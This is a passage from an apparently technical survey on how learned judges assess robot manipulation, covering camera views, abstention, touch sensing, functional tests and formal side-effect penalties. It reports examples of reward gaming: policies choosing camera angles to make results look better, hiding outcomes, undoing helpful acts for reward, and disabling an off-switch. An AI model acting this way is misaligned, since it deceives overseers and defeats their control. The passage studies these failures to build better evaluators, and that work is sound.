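Adding a second camera reduces the lowest possible error if it shows what the first one misses. If it revealed the cup in half of the runs where the cup is hidden from the first camera, regardless of how those runs ended, the lowest possible error across all the hidden runs would fall from 20% to 10%. A judge may still not benefit, depending on how it combines the pictures.

Liang and colleagues compared how well judges did with one camera and with several, using the same average F1. The general-purpose models and Jev 1.14 were tested on 205 clips and the specialised judges on a larger set of videos, so small differences between rows mean little.

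| Judge | How it received the views | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine, four versions | Separate camera inputs | +0.072 to +0.101 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, neighbouring frames | Separate images | +0.092 |
| SOLE-R1 | One external and one wrist camera | +0.048 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, neighbouring frames | Separate images | +0.042 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, neighbouring frames | Separate images | +0.022 |
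| Jev 1.14, whole videos | Mostly separate images | −0.003 |
| Flora-Rewarder | Views tiled into one picture | −0.010 |

Robo-Dopamine and SOLE-R1 gave better results with a poor main view plus the other cameras than with a sufficient view alone, so these judges did recover the missing evidence from the other cameras. Robo-Dopamine's gain may be partly because its single-camera version was put at a disadvantage by receiving the same image in three inputs designed for different cameras.

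GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.727 with all three views together, 0.635 with the main view alone, and about 0.68 with a majority vote among its verdicts on the separate views. It gained almost as much from the extra views (0.086) on clips where each view was sufficient on its own. Extra cameras therefore seem to make visible events easier to interpret as well as revealing hidden ones. But with whole videos, the majority vote did better than the joint input for all four general-purpose models compared.

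The choice of main camera also affects the judges' answers. On 18 clips, the answers of all seven judges tested changed more often when a different camera filled the main input than when the same input was run twice.

Averaging separate verdicts works badly when one camera has the decisive view. If a clear camera gives a completion score of 1.0 and a blocked one gives 0.2, the average is 0.6, even though the clear view alone shows that the task was completed. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapts Robometer to process two synchronised cameras together, and also gives it the line of sight for each patch of the image, calculated from the camera's position and lens.

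In a simulated task of stacking one cube on another, an ordinary fine-tuned Robometer had an average progress error of 0.140 from familiar camera angles, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging its progress estimates from two cameras didn't help (0.145), but processing both views together reduced the error to 0.046. Compared with averaging, processing the views together reduced the error by 41% to 69% across four simulated tasks, and by about 21% on three real tasks with a fixed and a wrist camera.

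These gains come from a separate model for each task, with 420 training trajectories per task in simulation. Unlike the models used for averaging, the joint model also trained on pairs of views and received the camera geometry. Tu and colleagues point out that geometry helps a model interpret a picture but can't recover anything out of sight.

### Allowing "cannot tell"

If no camera shows the outcome, a judge can avoid a wrong verdict by declining to give one. This is worthwhile when the expected damage from guessing outweighs the effort of finding out. Suppose one in five hidden runs fails, a wrongly accepted run wastes ten minutes of later work, and a person can check the cup in one minute. Accepting a hidden run wastes two minutes on average, so checking takes less time.

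Zhang, Qian and colleagues (*ProgressLM*, 2026) tested whether models decline to estimate a task's progress when the question is unanswerable. Each model received a demonstration of a task and a single picture from another moment, and had to estimate the percentage completed or answer "N/A". The researchers made some cases unanswerable by altering the demonstration or the picture so that the two no longer matched. Most of the 14 models still gave percentages for these cases.

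Zhang and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter model on 45,000 examples. It recognised unanswerable cases much more reliably, but it also refused to answer 7.9% of the answerable ones. When the demonstration consisted of pictures, it wrongly refused 0.1% of cases if the camera angle matched and 11.7% if it didn't. For the general-purpose model InternVL3.5 (38 billion parameters), the rate rose from 0.5% with matching angles to 51.3% without. The models therefore seem to refuse some cases because the viewpoint is unfamiliar, even when the picture contains enough information.

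The test also doesn't cover the hidden cup. Liang and colleagues note that ProgressLM's "N/A" means the picture doesn't match the demonstration, whereas a blocked camera can produce a picture that does match. Nobody has yet shown on RRM-Bench-1K that a judge can abstain when the decisive view is missing and answer when it is present.

Abstaining is harder to use in training because someone must choose the reward for a "cannot tell" verdict. If that reward is zero, training pushes the policy to keep its work in view, even if that makes the work worse. If it is close to the average, a poor policy can earn a higher reward by hiding its results.

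### Moving to look

The robot could also move a camera and look behind the box. If one run in ten ends behind the box and each look takes five seconds, this adds half a second to the average attempt. If the view is clear, it also removes the two-percentage-point floor. Liang and colleagues list requesting the decisive view as a research direction but report no measurement of its benefit. Their benchmark couldn't measure it because it consists of finished recordings, so the camera can't be moved.

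A wrist camera moves with the arm that the policy controls. If training rewards the policy for what that camera shows, the policy could learn to choose angles that make its results look better than they are, much as the simulated gripper did in 2017. A fixed inspection routine that the policy can't alter would reduce this risk. The inspection must also happen before anyone resets the scene, without knocking the cup over.

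### Who has more information

Lang and colleagues assume that the policy has complete information and the judge only part of it. With real robots, each usually has information the other lacks. The policy may receive joint positions and force readings that don't appear on video. The judge may have cameras that the policy doesn't use, and it can watch the whole attempt, including what happens after the robot lets go. If the cup rolls out from behind the box two seconds after its release, the judge can reject the attempt based on footage that wasn't available to the policy when it opened the gripper.

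Developers can often remove the policy's advantage by giving the judge the robot's sensor logs. If a gripper's fingers close until they meet, it isn't holding anything, even if the camera seems to show a grasp. Readings of finger position and contact would probably have revealed the false grasp in OpenAI's experiment, but the evaluators had only video. If a judge receives everything the policy received, plus a record of how the attempt ended and a view from an outside camera, its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the policy's, though it may do worse if it uses that information poorly.

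The judge loses much of this advantage if it has to judge an action before the robot moves. It then has no outcome to check, and if it also relies on the policy's cameras, it has the same blind spots.

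## Contact forces that video does not record

No camera angle directly shows how hard a gripper is squeezing a cup, though a better angle can reveal a cup hidden behind a box. Many tasks depend on such forces. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) calls tasks "contact-rich" when success depends not only on reaching the right position but also on friction, jamming, force control, and compliance (how far things give under load).

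### Grip, slip and jamming

Where a fingertip presses on an object, the contact force has two parts. The normal force $f_n$ pushes straight into the surface, and the tangential force $f_t$ acts along it. The contact holds as long as

$$f_t \le \mu f_n,$$

where $\mu$, the coefficient of friction, depends on the two surfaces. Friction supplies whatever tangential force the load requires, up to that limit. Beyond it the surfaces slide, and because sliding friction is usually weaker than static friction, a slip tends to continue once it has started.

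Suppose two fingers hold a 0.5-kilogram part from the sides and $\mu$ is 0.4. The part weighs about 4.9 newtons, so each finger has to carry 2.45 N, and

$$f_n \ge \frac{2.45}{0.4} \approx 6.1\ \text{N}.$$

A grip of 6 N per finger drops the part, while 6.3 N holds it. Even at 7 N, the part slips if the arm accelerates upwards at more than about 1.4 m/s², or if dust lowers the coefficient of friction, $\mu$, to 0.34. Video doesn't show how close the part is to slipping, because it hangs still between the fingers until it falls.

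A grip of 30 N also holds the part and can look the same as a grip of 7 N. If compressing the part by one millimetre takes 1,000 N, the extra 23 N squeezes it by 0.023 millimetres, far less than a pixel in most camera views. Yet the tighter grip may crack the part when the looser one would not. Soft objects deform more, so cameras do provide some evidence of force. *ForceBand* (2026) estimated the force of people's fingers from muscle signals at the wrist, and found that images gave useful cues about contact but no reliable estimate of the size of the hidden forces.

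Jamming is just as abrupt. Suppose a plug is in its socket to a depth $L$, and the robot pushes with force $F$ along a line that misses the plug's axis by a distance $e$. The push tends to turn the plug. The socket walls resist with two opposite normal forces $N$, one at each end of the inserted part, and these balance the turning effect when $NL = Fe$. Each wall contact can supply friction of up to $\mu N$, so the plug slides in only if

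$$F > 2\mu N = \frac{2\mu F e}{L} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e < \frac{L}{2\mu}.$$

The force $F$ cancels out, so pushing harder doesn't free a jammed plug. With $\mu = 0.4$ and a depth of 5 millimetres, the plug slides in if the push is 6 millimetres off the axis and jams if it is 6.5 millimetres off. This simplified model leaves out the socket's spring contacts.

In *Contact Harness* (2026), an agent built on a vision-language model failed in 14 of 150 attempts to insert connectors. Some small plugs turned between the robot's fingers because their housings had too little contact area for friction to hold them. The robot could not grip harder without damaging the membrane of its touch sensor. With Micro USB plugs, the camera image was too blurry for the agent to tell whether the plug was resting on the correct surface or had jammed.

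### A seated plug and a blocked plug

A force reading at a single moment is not enough to tell whether a charger is plugged in either, because the charger pushes back both when its pins reach the end of the holes and when they hit the plastic beside them. The two cases differ in the earlier motion, since a seated plug moved inwards before it stopped, while a blocked one stopped at the surface.

A written rule can use part of this history. In *Vision-Force Admittance Learning for Peg Insertion into a Movable Hole* (2026), a peak in force marks when a fastener engages. If the force passes a threshold without such a peak, the program classifies the attempt as a failure, and the robot moves up and starts again.

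In *CoTacWAM*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a network to make this distinction. Their robot has a touch-sensing pad on each of its two fingers, and the failure detector runs separately from the policy.

1. The detector receives the force and torque on both pads, along with the motion of the arm's joints and the gripper.
2. A small recurrent network, which carries a summary of past readings forward from moment to moment, turns this history into a failure score.
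3. If the score stays above a threshold for long enough, the detector reports a failure. A brief spike in force or a short pause doesn't trigger it.
4. The policy then receives a snapshot of the contact at that moment and an instruction to adjust, and it withdraws the plug.
5. A second output of the same network checks that the plug has moved back, that the load has dropped and that the gripper still holds the plug. The robot then resumes the task.

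On recorded insertion attempts, the detector caught 95.0% of failures. In 86.3% of failed attempts, it both caught the failure and recognised when the withdrawal was complete. The labels came from rules about events in the recordings, so these figures measure agreement with the rules, which may sometimes be wrong. Jin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, which is needed to judge the detector because one that always reported failure would catch 100% of failures.

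The robot inserted the plug in 10 of 20 trials without retries and in 16 of 20 with up to five retries inside a three-minute limit. For wiping a whiteboard, the count rose from 16 to 20. The detector is evidently useful, since constant false alarms would have made the robot pull out good plugs. The gain is weaker evidence of the detector's accuracy, because if every try had an independent 50% chance, one retry would raise the success rate to 75% and two would raise it to 87.5%.

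### What touch does for policies

Most of the evidence on touch concerns policies. Yang, Tangri and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute trained policies for one robot arm with and without a wrist camera, and with and without touch-sensing pads on the fingers (*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, 2026). Every policy also received images from two other cameras. For each task, the researchers used the same demonstrations, network design and training settings for every policy, and ran each policy 60 times from matched starting positions.

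| Task | Neither | Wrist camera only | Touch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

Touch alone did better than the wrist camera alone on all three tasks. The difference was statistically significant for the bag and the whiteboard but not for the plug. The study used one type of sensor and one learning method, and it trained each policy only once, so it can't show how much the results would vary with retraining.

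These numbers measure how well policies act, and touch can improve a policy's actions without making it better at recognising success. In the wiping task, for example, the robot with only the wrist camera picked up the eraser in 31 trials and wiped the board successfully in 28 of them. With only touch, it picked up the eraser in 48 trials and succeeded in 43. Both policies succeeded in about 90% of the trials in which they picked up the eraser, so touch helped almost entirely by making the pick-up more reliable. The comparison is rough because the two groups of trials differ, but it gives little reason to think that a wrist camera misses the contact between eraser and board.

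Dogan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Touch*, observed something closer to judging. They drew fingertip sensor readings as arrows on the camera images given to a VLA, and compared this with giving it ordinary images. After missing a grasp, the policy usually tried again with or without touch. When the object was a transparent test tube, though, it tried again only if it had touch, and otherwise the trial ran out of time. Dogan and colleagues suggest that the tube is so hard to see that the policy couldn't tell from ordinary images that its grasp had failed.

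The policy with arrows picked up the tube in 24 of 30 trials and inserted it in 16, while the policy with ordinary images picked it up in 5 and never inserted it. When the images showed only the sensors' positions, with no contact readings, the policy picked up the tube 21 times and inserted it 7 times, so much of the improvement, at least in picking up, came from marking where the fingers were. On the charger task, the policy with arrows made only 2 successful insertions in 30 trials, and the policy with ordinary images made none.

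Adding touch can make a policy worse. In *Visuo-tactile Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation with Auxiliary Tactile Dynamics Prediction* (2026), a policy using only cameras succeeded 42.7% of the time, and adding fingertip readings lowered this to 33.7%. The rate rose to 59.0% only when training also included predicting how the touch readings would change. *VT-WAM* (2026) reports a similar result for tasks such as wiping, in which the wrist camera's picture barely changes while the contact does. A policy that took touch as an extra input succeeded 33.33% of the time, compared with 36.67% for a policy that used only cameras and 81.67% for a model that also learned to predict how its touch sensors would deform. These three policies differ in other ways too, but developers of judges should probably expect the same difficulty, because a network with access to force readings doesn't automatically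 learn to use them.

### Judges that use touch

In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a progress estimator on touch alone. They adapted ReWiND, a reward function that learns from rewound videos, by replacing the images with maps of how each fingertip sensor deforms. For each simulated task, they trained the estimator on 200 successful and 800 failed attempts. The estimator scored successes much higher than failures it had not been trained on, including when the object was in a new position.

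They then added its score to the reward of robots learning by trial and error. Success at threading a nut rose from 34% to 56% in simulation, and a real arm's success at picking up a cube rose from 37% to 97%. In the nut experiment, the original reward covered reaching, lifting, moving and placing but not stable grasping or precise contact, and there was no camera-based judge. The result shows that a judge can learn something useful from touch, but not that it learns more than a camera-based judge would. Wu and colleagues also report that combining touch-based and camera-based rewards improved learning further, which suggests that each adds something the other lacks.

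TaRL, however, would probably miss the cracked part. Before scoring an attempt, the program divides all its touch readings by the largest one, so that the score depends on the pattern of contact and carries over to other objects. This removes the absolute force that the sensor measured, so a grip that peaks at 7 N and one that peaks at 30 N look nearly identical if their forces rise and fall in the same way.

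Jin and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence more directly. They trained a shared output layer to predict, from either the wrist camera's image or the touch readings, whether the fingers were touching the grasped object and whether the force was absent, light, medium or high.

| Evidence | Contact or not | Strength of force |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | 99.91% | 93.33% |
| Wrist image | 92.65% | 79.23% |

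Always giving the most common answer to the contact question would have been right 81.37% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the wrist image removed about three fifths of the errors and touch removed nearly all of them. Touch had an advantage because the correct answers came from the touch sensors themselves. The questions are also about the grip rather than the task. A verdict of "contact, medium force" can be correct when the robot is holding a plug firmly but the pins are beside the holes.

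A robot's joint readings are another source of evidence that doesn't require fingertip sensors. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) compares them with vision for catching simulated failures recorded as successes. When the robot moved an object from one place to another, the joint readings were enough, because the failures changed the weight on the arm. Insertion was the only task where the two differed much. Even there, the useful signal in the joint readings was so small that noise in a real robot's sensors would have hidden it, which the study counts in favour of vision.

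None of these experiments tested the same success detector on the same real attempts with and without touch data. That comparison would show most directly how much force data helps a judge.

### Predicting touch from images

Cameras may capture more of the contact than the examples above imply. In *Imagining the Sense of Touch*, Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a model called TacImag to predict a touch sensor's readings from camera images and the robot's joint positions. In tests, they replaced the sensor with a dummy finger of the same shape and gave the policy the predictions instead. With a predicted map of forces, the policy screwed in a light bulb in 13 of 15 trials, up from 4 with cameras alone. Successes rose from 3 to 9 for wiping and from 1 to 6 for pushing a belt into a slot.

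TacImag predicts contact forces from images and joint positions alone, so if its predictions help, those inputs must already contain evidence that the policy had trouble using. One such clue may be a slight change in how a bulb turns as it tightens. In simulation, predicted force maps were almost as useful as real ones. The average success rate over six tasks was 53.6% with cameras alone, 57.5% with predicted force maps and 58.2% with real ones.

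The method helps little when the camera view lacks the relevant clue. In one task, the robot sorted golf balls from ping-pong balls, and the model predicted how a touch sensor would image the ball's surface. Predictions from the wrist camera, which shows the surface at close range, raised successes from 5 to 11 out of 15, while predictions from the front camera raised them only from 4 to 5. The wrong kind of prediction doesn't help either. In wiping and belt insertion, the policy did slightly worse with predicted surface images, used in place of force maps, than with cameras alone, though 15 trials are too few to show that the images did harm.

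FELT, a system by Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), also predicts touch from camera images. Passing its internal features to a policy raised success by 15 to 22.5 percentage points on four real tasks, with 40 trials per task. Real touch sensors raised it by about as much. As a control, the researchers used general-purpose image features instead, which gave no consistent improvement.

FELT correctly predicted whether a finger was in contact 81.6% of the time, but it is much less accurate about the size of forces. When Li and colleagues estimated the total intensity of contact from its features, the errors were 31% to 82% larger than with real touch readings, depending on the task. Its features were better than real touch readings for predicting where the gripper would move next, so some of the policy's improvement may have come from information about motion. Li and colleagues say the method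 can fail when something blocks much of the view or when the contact leaves no visual trace. The predicted readings also sometimes fluctuate while the real ones hold steady, which could cause false alarms in a monitor that checks forces against a limit.

A camera-based judge can often detect whether the fingers are touching the part, but distinguishing a 7 N press from a 30 N press is much harder. A good success rate for a policy with predicted touch doesn't show that its predicted forces are accurate enough to judge damage.

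### Tugging the plug

Instead of measuring a force, a judge can sometimes use a functional test, which makes the force produce a visible result. Pulling on a plug shows whether the socket holds it, and the ContactBench criterion of pushing the charger further in is similar. Some tasks have a functional test built in. In Zhang and colleagues' light-bulb task, the bulb lights up when the robot has turned it far enough to close the circuit, so even a poor camera can confirm the connection. For a charger in a live outlet, the equivalent test is whether current flows to the phone.

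The robot can do the tugging itself, but it has to choose the force carefully. Suppose a fully seated plug comes out at 15 N and a half-inserted one at 6 N. A tug of 10 N distinguishes the two. By the friction condition, two fingers with $\mu = 0.4$ can pull that hard without slipping only if each presses with at least

$$\frac{10}{2 \times 0.4} = 12.5\ \text{N}.$$

With a grip of 7 N, the fingers slide off when the pull reaches 5.6 N. The half-inserted plug then stays where it is, which looks like a pass on video. The robot needs to confirm that it applied the full 10 N pull, for example with a force sensor at the wrist.

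The right force for a tug test differs between sockets. Xiang and colleagues measured forces of 5 to 37 N for pushing a charger in. If the forces for pulling one out vary as widely, a tug that suits a stiff socket will pull a properly inserted plug out of a loose socket. The test also takes time, wears the parts, and can loosen the plug without removing it.

Each functional test checks only one property. Current can flow through a plug that isn't fully in and has live metal exposed, and a firmly seated plug may be in an outlet that has no power. Neither testing for current nor checking that the plug is firmly seated would reveal a cracked casing, and testing the casing's strength by loading it until it breaks would destroy it. A tester can break a sample of the parts that a robot has handled to estimate how often its grip weakens them, but this evaluates the robot's policy and leaves the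 remaining parts unchecked.

Where a tug is safe, it makes judging much easier than doing. To insert the charger, the robot has to line up pins that the wrist camera can't see, but pulling on it afterwards takes no alignment because the plug is already between the fingers and the direction of the pull is known. However, the judge needs permission to act on the scene, and each action could damage something.

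## Checking that nothing else was harmed

A tug on the charger can show that the plug is in, but not whether the arm knocked over a glass on the way to the socket. Checking that nothing else went wrong takes far more evidence than checking that the task was done.

A completion check usually covers a few facts about the final state, such as a plug's depth and angle. But a side effect, which is a change the task did not call for, can happen to any object at any moment. Some side effects are not visible at the end. If the gripper touches raw chicken and then a clean plate, it can contaminate the plate without changing how it looks.

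The judge also has to decide which changes count as side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a robot that breaks a vase by taking a shortcut with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only the broken vase is a side effect. Other changes aren't caused by the robot at all, such as when somebody takes a cup from the table while it works. The judge therefore needs a baseline, which is an account of what would have happened without the robot.

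### Fifty objects in a room

Suppose a room contains 50 objects, and a judge comparing pictures wrongly reports damage to an unharmed object 1% of the time. If these errors are independent, the chance of flagging a harmless run is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39.5\%.$$

If 2% of runs do some damage and the judge detects 80% of it, only about 4% of flagged runs involve real damage. To flag just 1% of harmless runs, the judge would need an error rate of 0.02% per object, and a threshold that strict would miss more real damage. The calculation overstates false alarms if errors occur together, for example because the light changed, and understates them if the judge has to check every object repeatedly during the run.

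Damage out of view is a separate problem. If the cameras show 40 of the 50 objects and the robot is equally likely to damage any of the 50, the judge has no evidence about a fifth of the damage. Changing the threshold doesn't help, as with the cup behind the box.

A record of what the robot touched would narrow the search. If the robot touched only three objects, checking those three would flag 3% of harmless runs. But this requires contact sensors along the whole arm, and it misses indirect damage, such as a glass that falls because the robot bumped the table.

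The robot can avoid many of these problems by keeping its arm inside a cleared area. Doing a job without causing harm can therefore be easier than showing afterwards that it caused none.

### Measuring what is no longer possible

Two proposed formal measures of side effects don't require a list of objects or types of damage. Both compare what the robot could still achieve after acting with what it could have achieved if it had not acted. They were designed as training penalties, but someone with a good enough model of the world could also use them to judge a run.

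Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the robot's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the difference between them, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for saving a second doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

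Their measure, relative reachability, starts from how easily the robot can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $S$:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr).$$

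Suppose the robot can break cups but not repair them, and $\gamma_r=1$. Breaking one cup puts half of all states out of reach, those in which it is intact, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5. Breaking ten cups gives a penalty of $1-2^{-10}$, or about 0.999. A cruder measure that checks only whether the baseline state is still reachable gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so once the robot has broken one cup, breaking more adds no penalty. Relative reachability does penalize each further cup, but the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, with the weights possibly learned from human feedback.

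Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action $a$ for changing how well the robot could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \bigl|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

$Q_{R_i}$ is the total reward the robot could expect on auxiliary goal $R_i$ if it pursued that goal from then on. The reward used for training is

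$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 8 and 2 if the robot does nothing and 10, 4 and 3 if it acts. The penalty is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, and dividing by 20, the total if the robot does nothing, gives 0.25. With $\lambda=0.67$, the default in the experiments, acting reduces the reward by about 0.17.

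Gains count as well as losses because a robot that hides from its operators to avoid being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains can also discourage useful changes. The auxiliary goals can be random. In one of Turner and colleagues' test worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect, which suggests that one kind of damage tends to interfere with many goals.

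### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, so judging the robot is like comparing before and after photographs. Every change counts against the robot, even one that someone else made, which gives a robot in training a reason to stop other people from changing things. In a simulated sushi restaurant, robots trained with this baseline and either measure took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it.

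Comparing the outcome with a world in which the robot never acted solves that problem but creates another. In a second test, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. Because the vase would have broken without the robot, the robot kept incurring a penalty while the vase was intact, so some robots collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

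Both groups of researchers therefore prefer a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone. This can miss delayed effects. Suppose an operator is about to switch the robot off, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth one point per step. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, disabling the off-switch gives a value of 250. Doing nothing for one step gives 249, because the robot could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being switched off would give 250. The remedy is to simulate further ahead, with the robot idle, both after the action and after doing nothing.

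Doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where taking no action at any moment leads to a crash. If the penalty for side effects is measured against doing nothing, spilling coffee in the car doesn't increase it. A robot arm carrying a pan of soup has the same problem if doing nothing means cutting the power.

Both papers tested these measures in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of a few squares, and neither reports a trial on a physical robot. Krakovna and colleagues call the exact form of relative reachability intractable for anything more complex, because it requires computing the reachability between every pair of states. Even if each of the 50 objects could only be intact or broken, there would be about $10^{15}$ states. A real robot also can't replay the same moment without acting, so the baseline would have to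 come from a model. Errors in that model would look like side effects.

### Letting go of a cup too early

A more practical approach is to write down specific things that must not happen. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, do this in temporal logic. Take the rule "never release the cup before something supports it". In their notation, a first version is

$$\Box\bigl(\text{Lifted}\rightarrow(\neg\text{Released}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{Supported})\bigr).$$

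The box means "at every moment", the arrow "if … then", $\neg$ "not" and $\mathbf{U}$ "until". Huang and colleagues use a rule of this form for cabinets and drawers. The robot must not let go of an object until the object is inside.

The first version has a flaw. "Until" also requires the support to arrive eventually, so a recording that ends while the robot is still holding the cup would break the rule. Huang and colleagues fix this by adding an alternative, that the robot never releases the object at all:

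$$\Box\bigl(\text{Lifted}\rightarrow\bigl((\neg\text{Released}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{Supported})\lor\Box\,\neg\text{Released}\bigr)\bigr).$$

A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that is in one of a few states and moves between them according to the facts in each frame. This rule needs three states. The automaton starts in "clear" and moves to "waiting" when the robot lifts the cup. It returns to "clear" if the cup gains support, or moves to "violated" if the robot lets go first.

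| Moment | Careful run | State | Careless run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup on the table | Clear | Cup on the table | Clear |
| 2 | Robot lifts the cup | Waiting | Robot lifts the cup | Waiting |
| 3 | Cup touches the shelf | Clear | Gripper opens in mid-air | Violated |
| 4 | Gripper opens | Clear | Cup lands on the shelf | Violated |

Both runs end with the cup on the shelf, so a check of the final state accepts both. The automaton distinguishes them because its state records whether the cup was still unsupported when the gripper opened.

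Once a rule is broken, an ordinary automaton would stay in the "violated" state for the rest of the run and miss later violations. Huang and colleagues therefore give each rule a recovery condition, and the check restarts when that condition is met. Their full system checks 20 rules at 20 frames per second, so it needs only about 400 automaton steps per second of recorded motion, plus the work of tracking recoveries.

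The harder part is knowing whether the cup is supported. Huang and colleagues read this from the simulator, which gives every contact, position and speed exactly. On a real robot, the same facts would come from imperfect sensors. If the robot holds the cup for 30 seconds, or 600 frames, and a sensor wrongly reports a release in one frame out of a thousand, the chance of at least one false violation is $1-0.999^{600}$, or about 45%. Requiring the signal to last for several frames removes brief errors, but not an error that lasts as long as the gripper hides the cup.

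Even with perfect information, the rules need tolerances. Huang and colleagues count a forbidden contact only if it lasts more than 20 frames, or one second. They chose this limit because 90% of the contacts they measured were no longer than that. Their collision rule doesn't depend on force, so a quick blow that cracks a bowl can pass while a gentle touch lasting two seconds fails.

### Successful runs that were unsafe

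The rules let Huang and colleagues score safety and success separately on the same runs. They tested policies on RoboCasa365's simulated kitchen tasks and LIBERO's tabletop tasks. Depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of the kitchen runs broke at least one rule, including some runs that completed the task. On LIBERO, 3% to 27% of runs broke a rule.

A raw count of violations favours robots that do very little, since a robot that never picks up a cup can't drop one. So Huang and colleagues also divide violations by the number of occasions when a rule applied. By this measure, failed runs were 1.7 to 7 times as risky as successful ones, so success is some evidence of safety. But for serving and plating food, successful runs had more violations per occasion (about 0.10) than all runs together (about 0.06).

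More successful policies weren't reliably safer. Across three ways of training the same model, the success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per occasion stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. On LIBERO, the more successful policies broke fewer rules. In the kitchen they tended to break slightly more, though with only five policies this could easily be chance.

The kitchen figures may overstate the policies' faults. Some tasks begin with raw food touching boards and plates, and the simulator has no way to wash anything, so a robot can break the contamination rule by doing what the task requires.

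Few evaluation methods judge both success and safety. The main table in the survey by Wan and colleagues lists ten example systems that judge success and ten that judge safety, with no overlap. *MANIGUARD* (2026), another safety benchmark, notes that recent safety tests built on LIBERO mostly check one moment at a time, which makes rules about the order of events hard to express. It also mentions OopsieVerse, which bases its safety scores on damage signals from the simulator.

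### Judges that reward a collision

Learned judges often miss harm that people notice. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, gave three of them a video of a robot instructed to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table "without colliding with the bowl". The lid hit the bowl, but ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL (using GPT-5) all gave high and rising rewards. GVL and ReWiND also kept raising their scores when another robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate.

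Tian and colleagues also measured how often the judges ranked two attempts in the same order as RoboArena's human evaluators. Random guessing would match the evaluators half the time. The judges agreed with them on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% for using tools.

These percentages don't measure safety alone, because the evaluators' scores also reflect whether the robot finished and how well it moved. The scoring method may also explain some of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues added up each judge's rewards over all time steps, so an attempt that takes twice as long as another with the same progress curve gets twice the total. The videos of the lid and the nuts are clearer evidence of missed harm, but there are only two of them.

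Tian and colleagues point out that missing sensor data can't fully explain the errors, since people noticed these faults without force or touch readings. They blame the shortage of failures in robot datasets, and add that developers often discard the failures they do record. A judge with this bias is particularly risky to use as a training signal. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which training against a fixed learned reward increased both task success and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object.

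Researchers can get examples of danger without causing it by making them artificially. Tian and colleagues point to ASIMOV, a 2025 dataset by Sermanet and colleagues that shows how to turn images of safe scenes into unsafe ones. Such images can test whether a judge recognises a hazard, whether or not the robot finishes its task. But Tian and colleagues note that these methods mostly produce still images, and a still image can't show that the robot let go of a cup too early.

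### Is a short list of hazards enough?

A practical reply is that nobody needs to prove that nothing was harmed. Most kitchen accidents fall into a few familiar kinds, so a judge can check for those and ignore the rest. Huang and colleagues' rules cover eight categories, including collisions, unstable grasps, spills and contamination, and draw on US workplace-safety and food-hygiene guidance. If each category had a 1% false-alarm rate per run, the judge would flag 7.7% of harmless runs instead of 39.5%.

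Rules of this kind can also cover objects that the rules don't name. Huang and colleagues attach 60 properties, such as "fragile" or "raw", to 262 kinds of objects and fixtures, so one rule about raw food applies to every raw item. The program's reports also seem trustworthy, since a reviewer agreed with all 81 violations it reported in recordings of human demonstrations.

That review provides much less evidence about what the program missed. The reviewer checked only 19 cases that the program had passed. All 19 passes were correct, but with so few checked, up to about 15% of the program's passes could still be wrong. The reviewer also judged each case against the rule in question, so the review couldn't reveal harm that no rule describes.

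Harms that the eight categories leave out are easy to find. Tian and colleagues mention a robot that tears a napkin while folding it, and no rule covers tearing. Cracking the part with a 30-newton grip would also pass, because the rules allow the robot to touch the object it is handling and don't limit its force. Developers could add a rule for each harm, but only after someone had thought of it.

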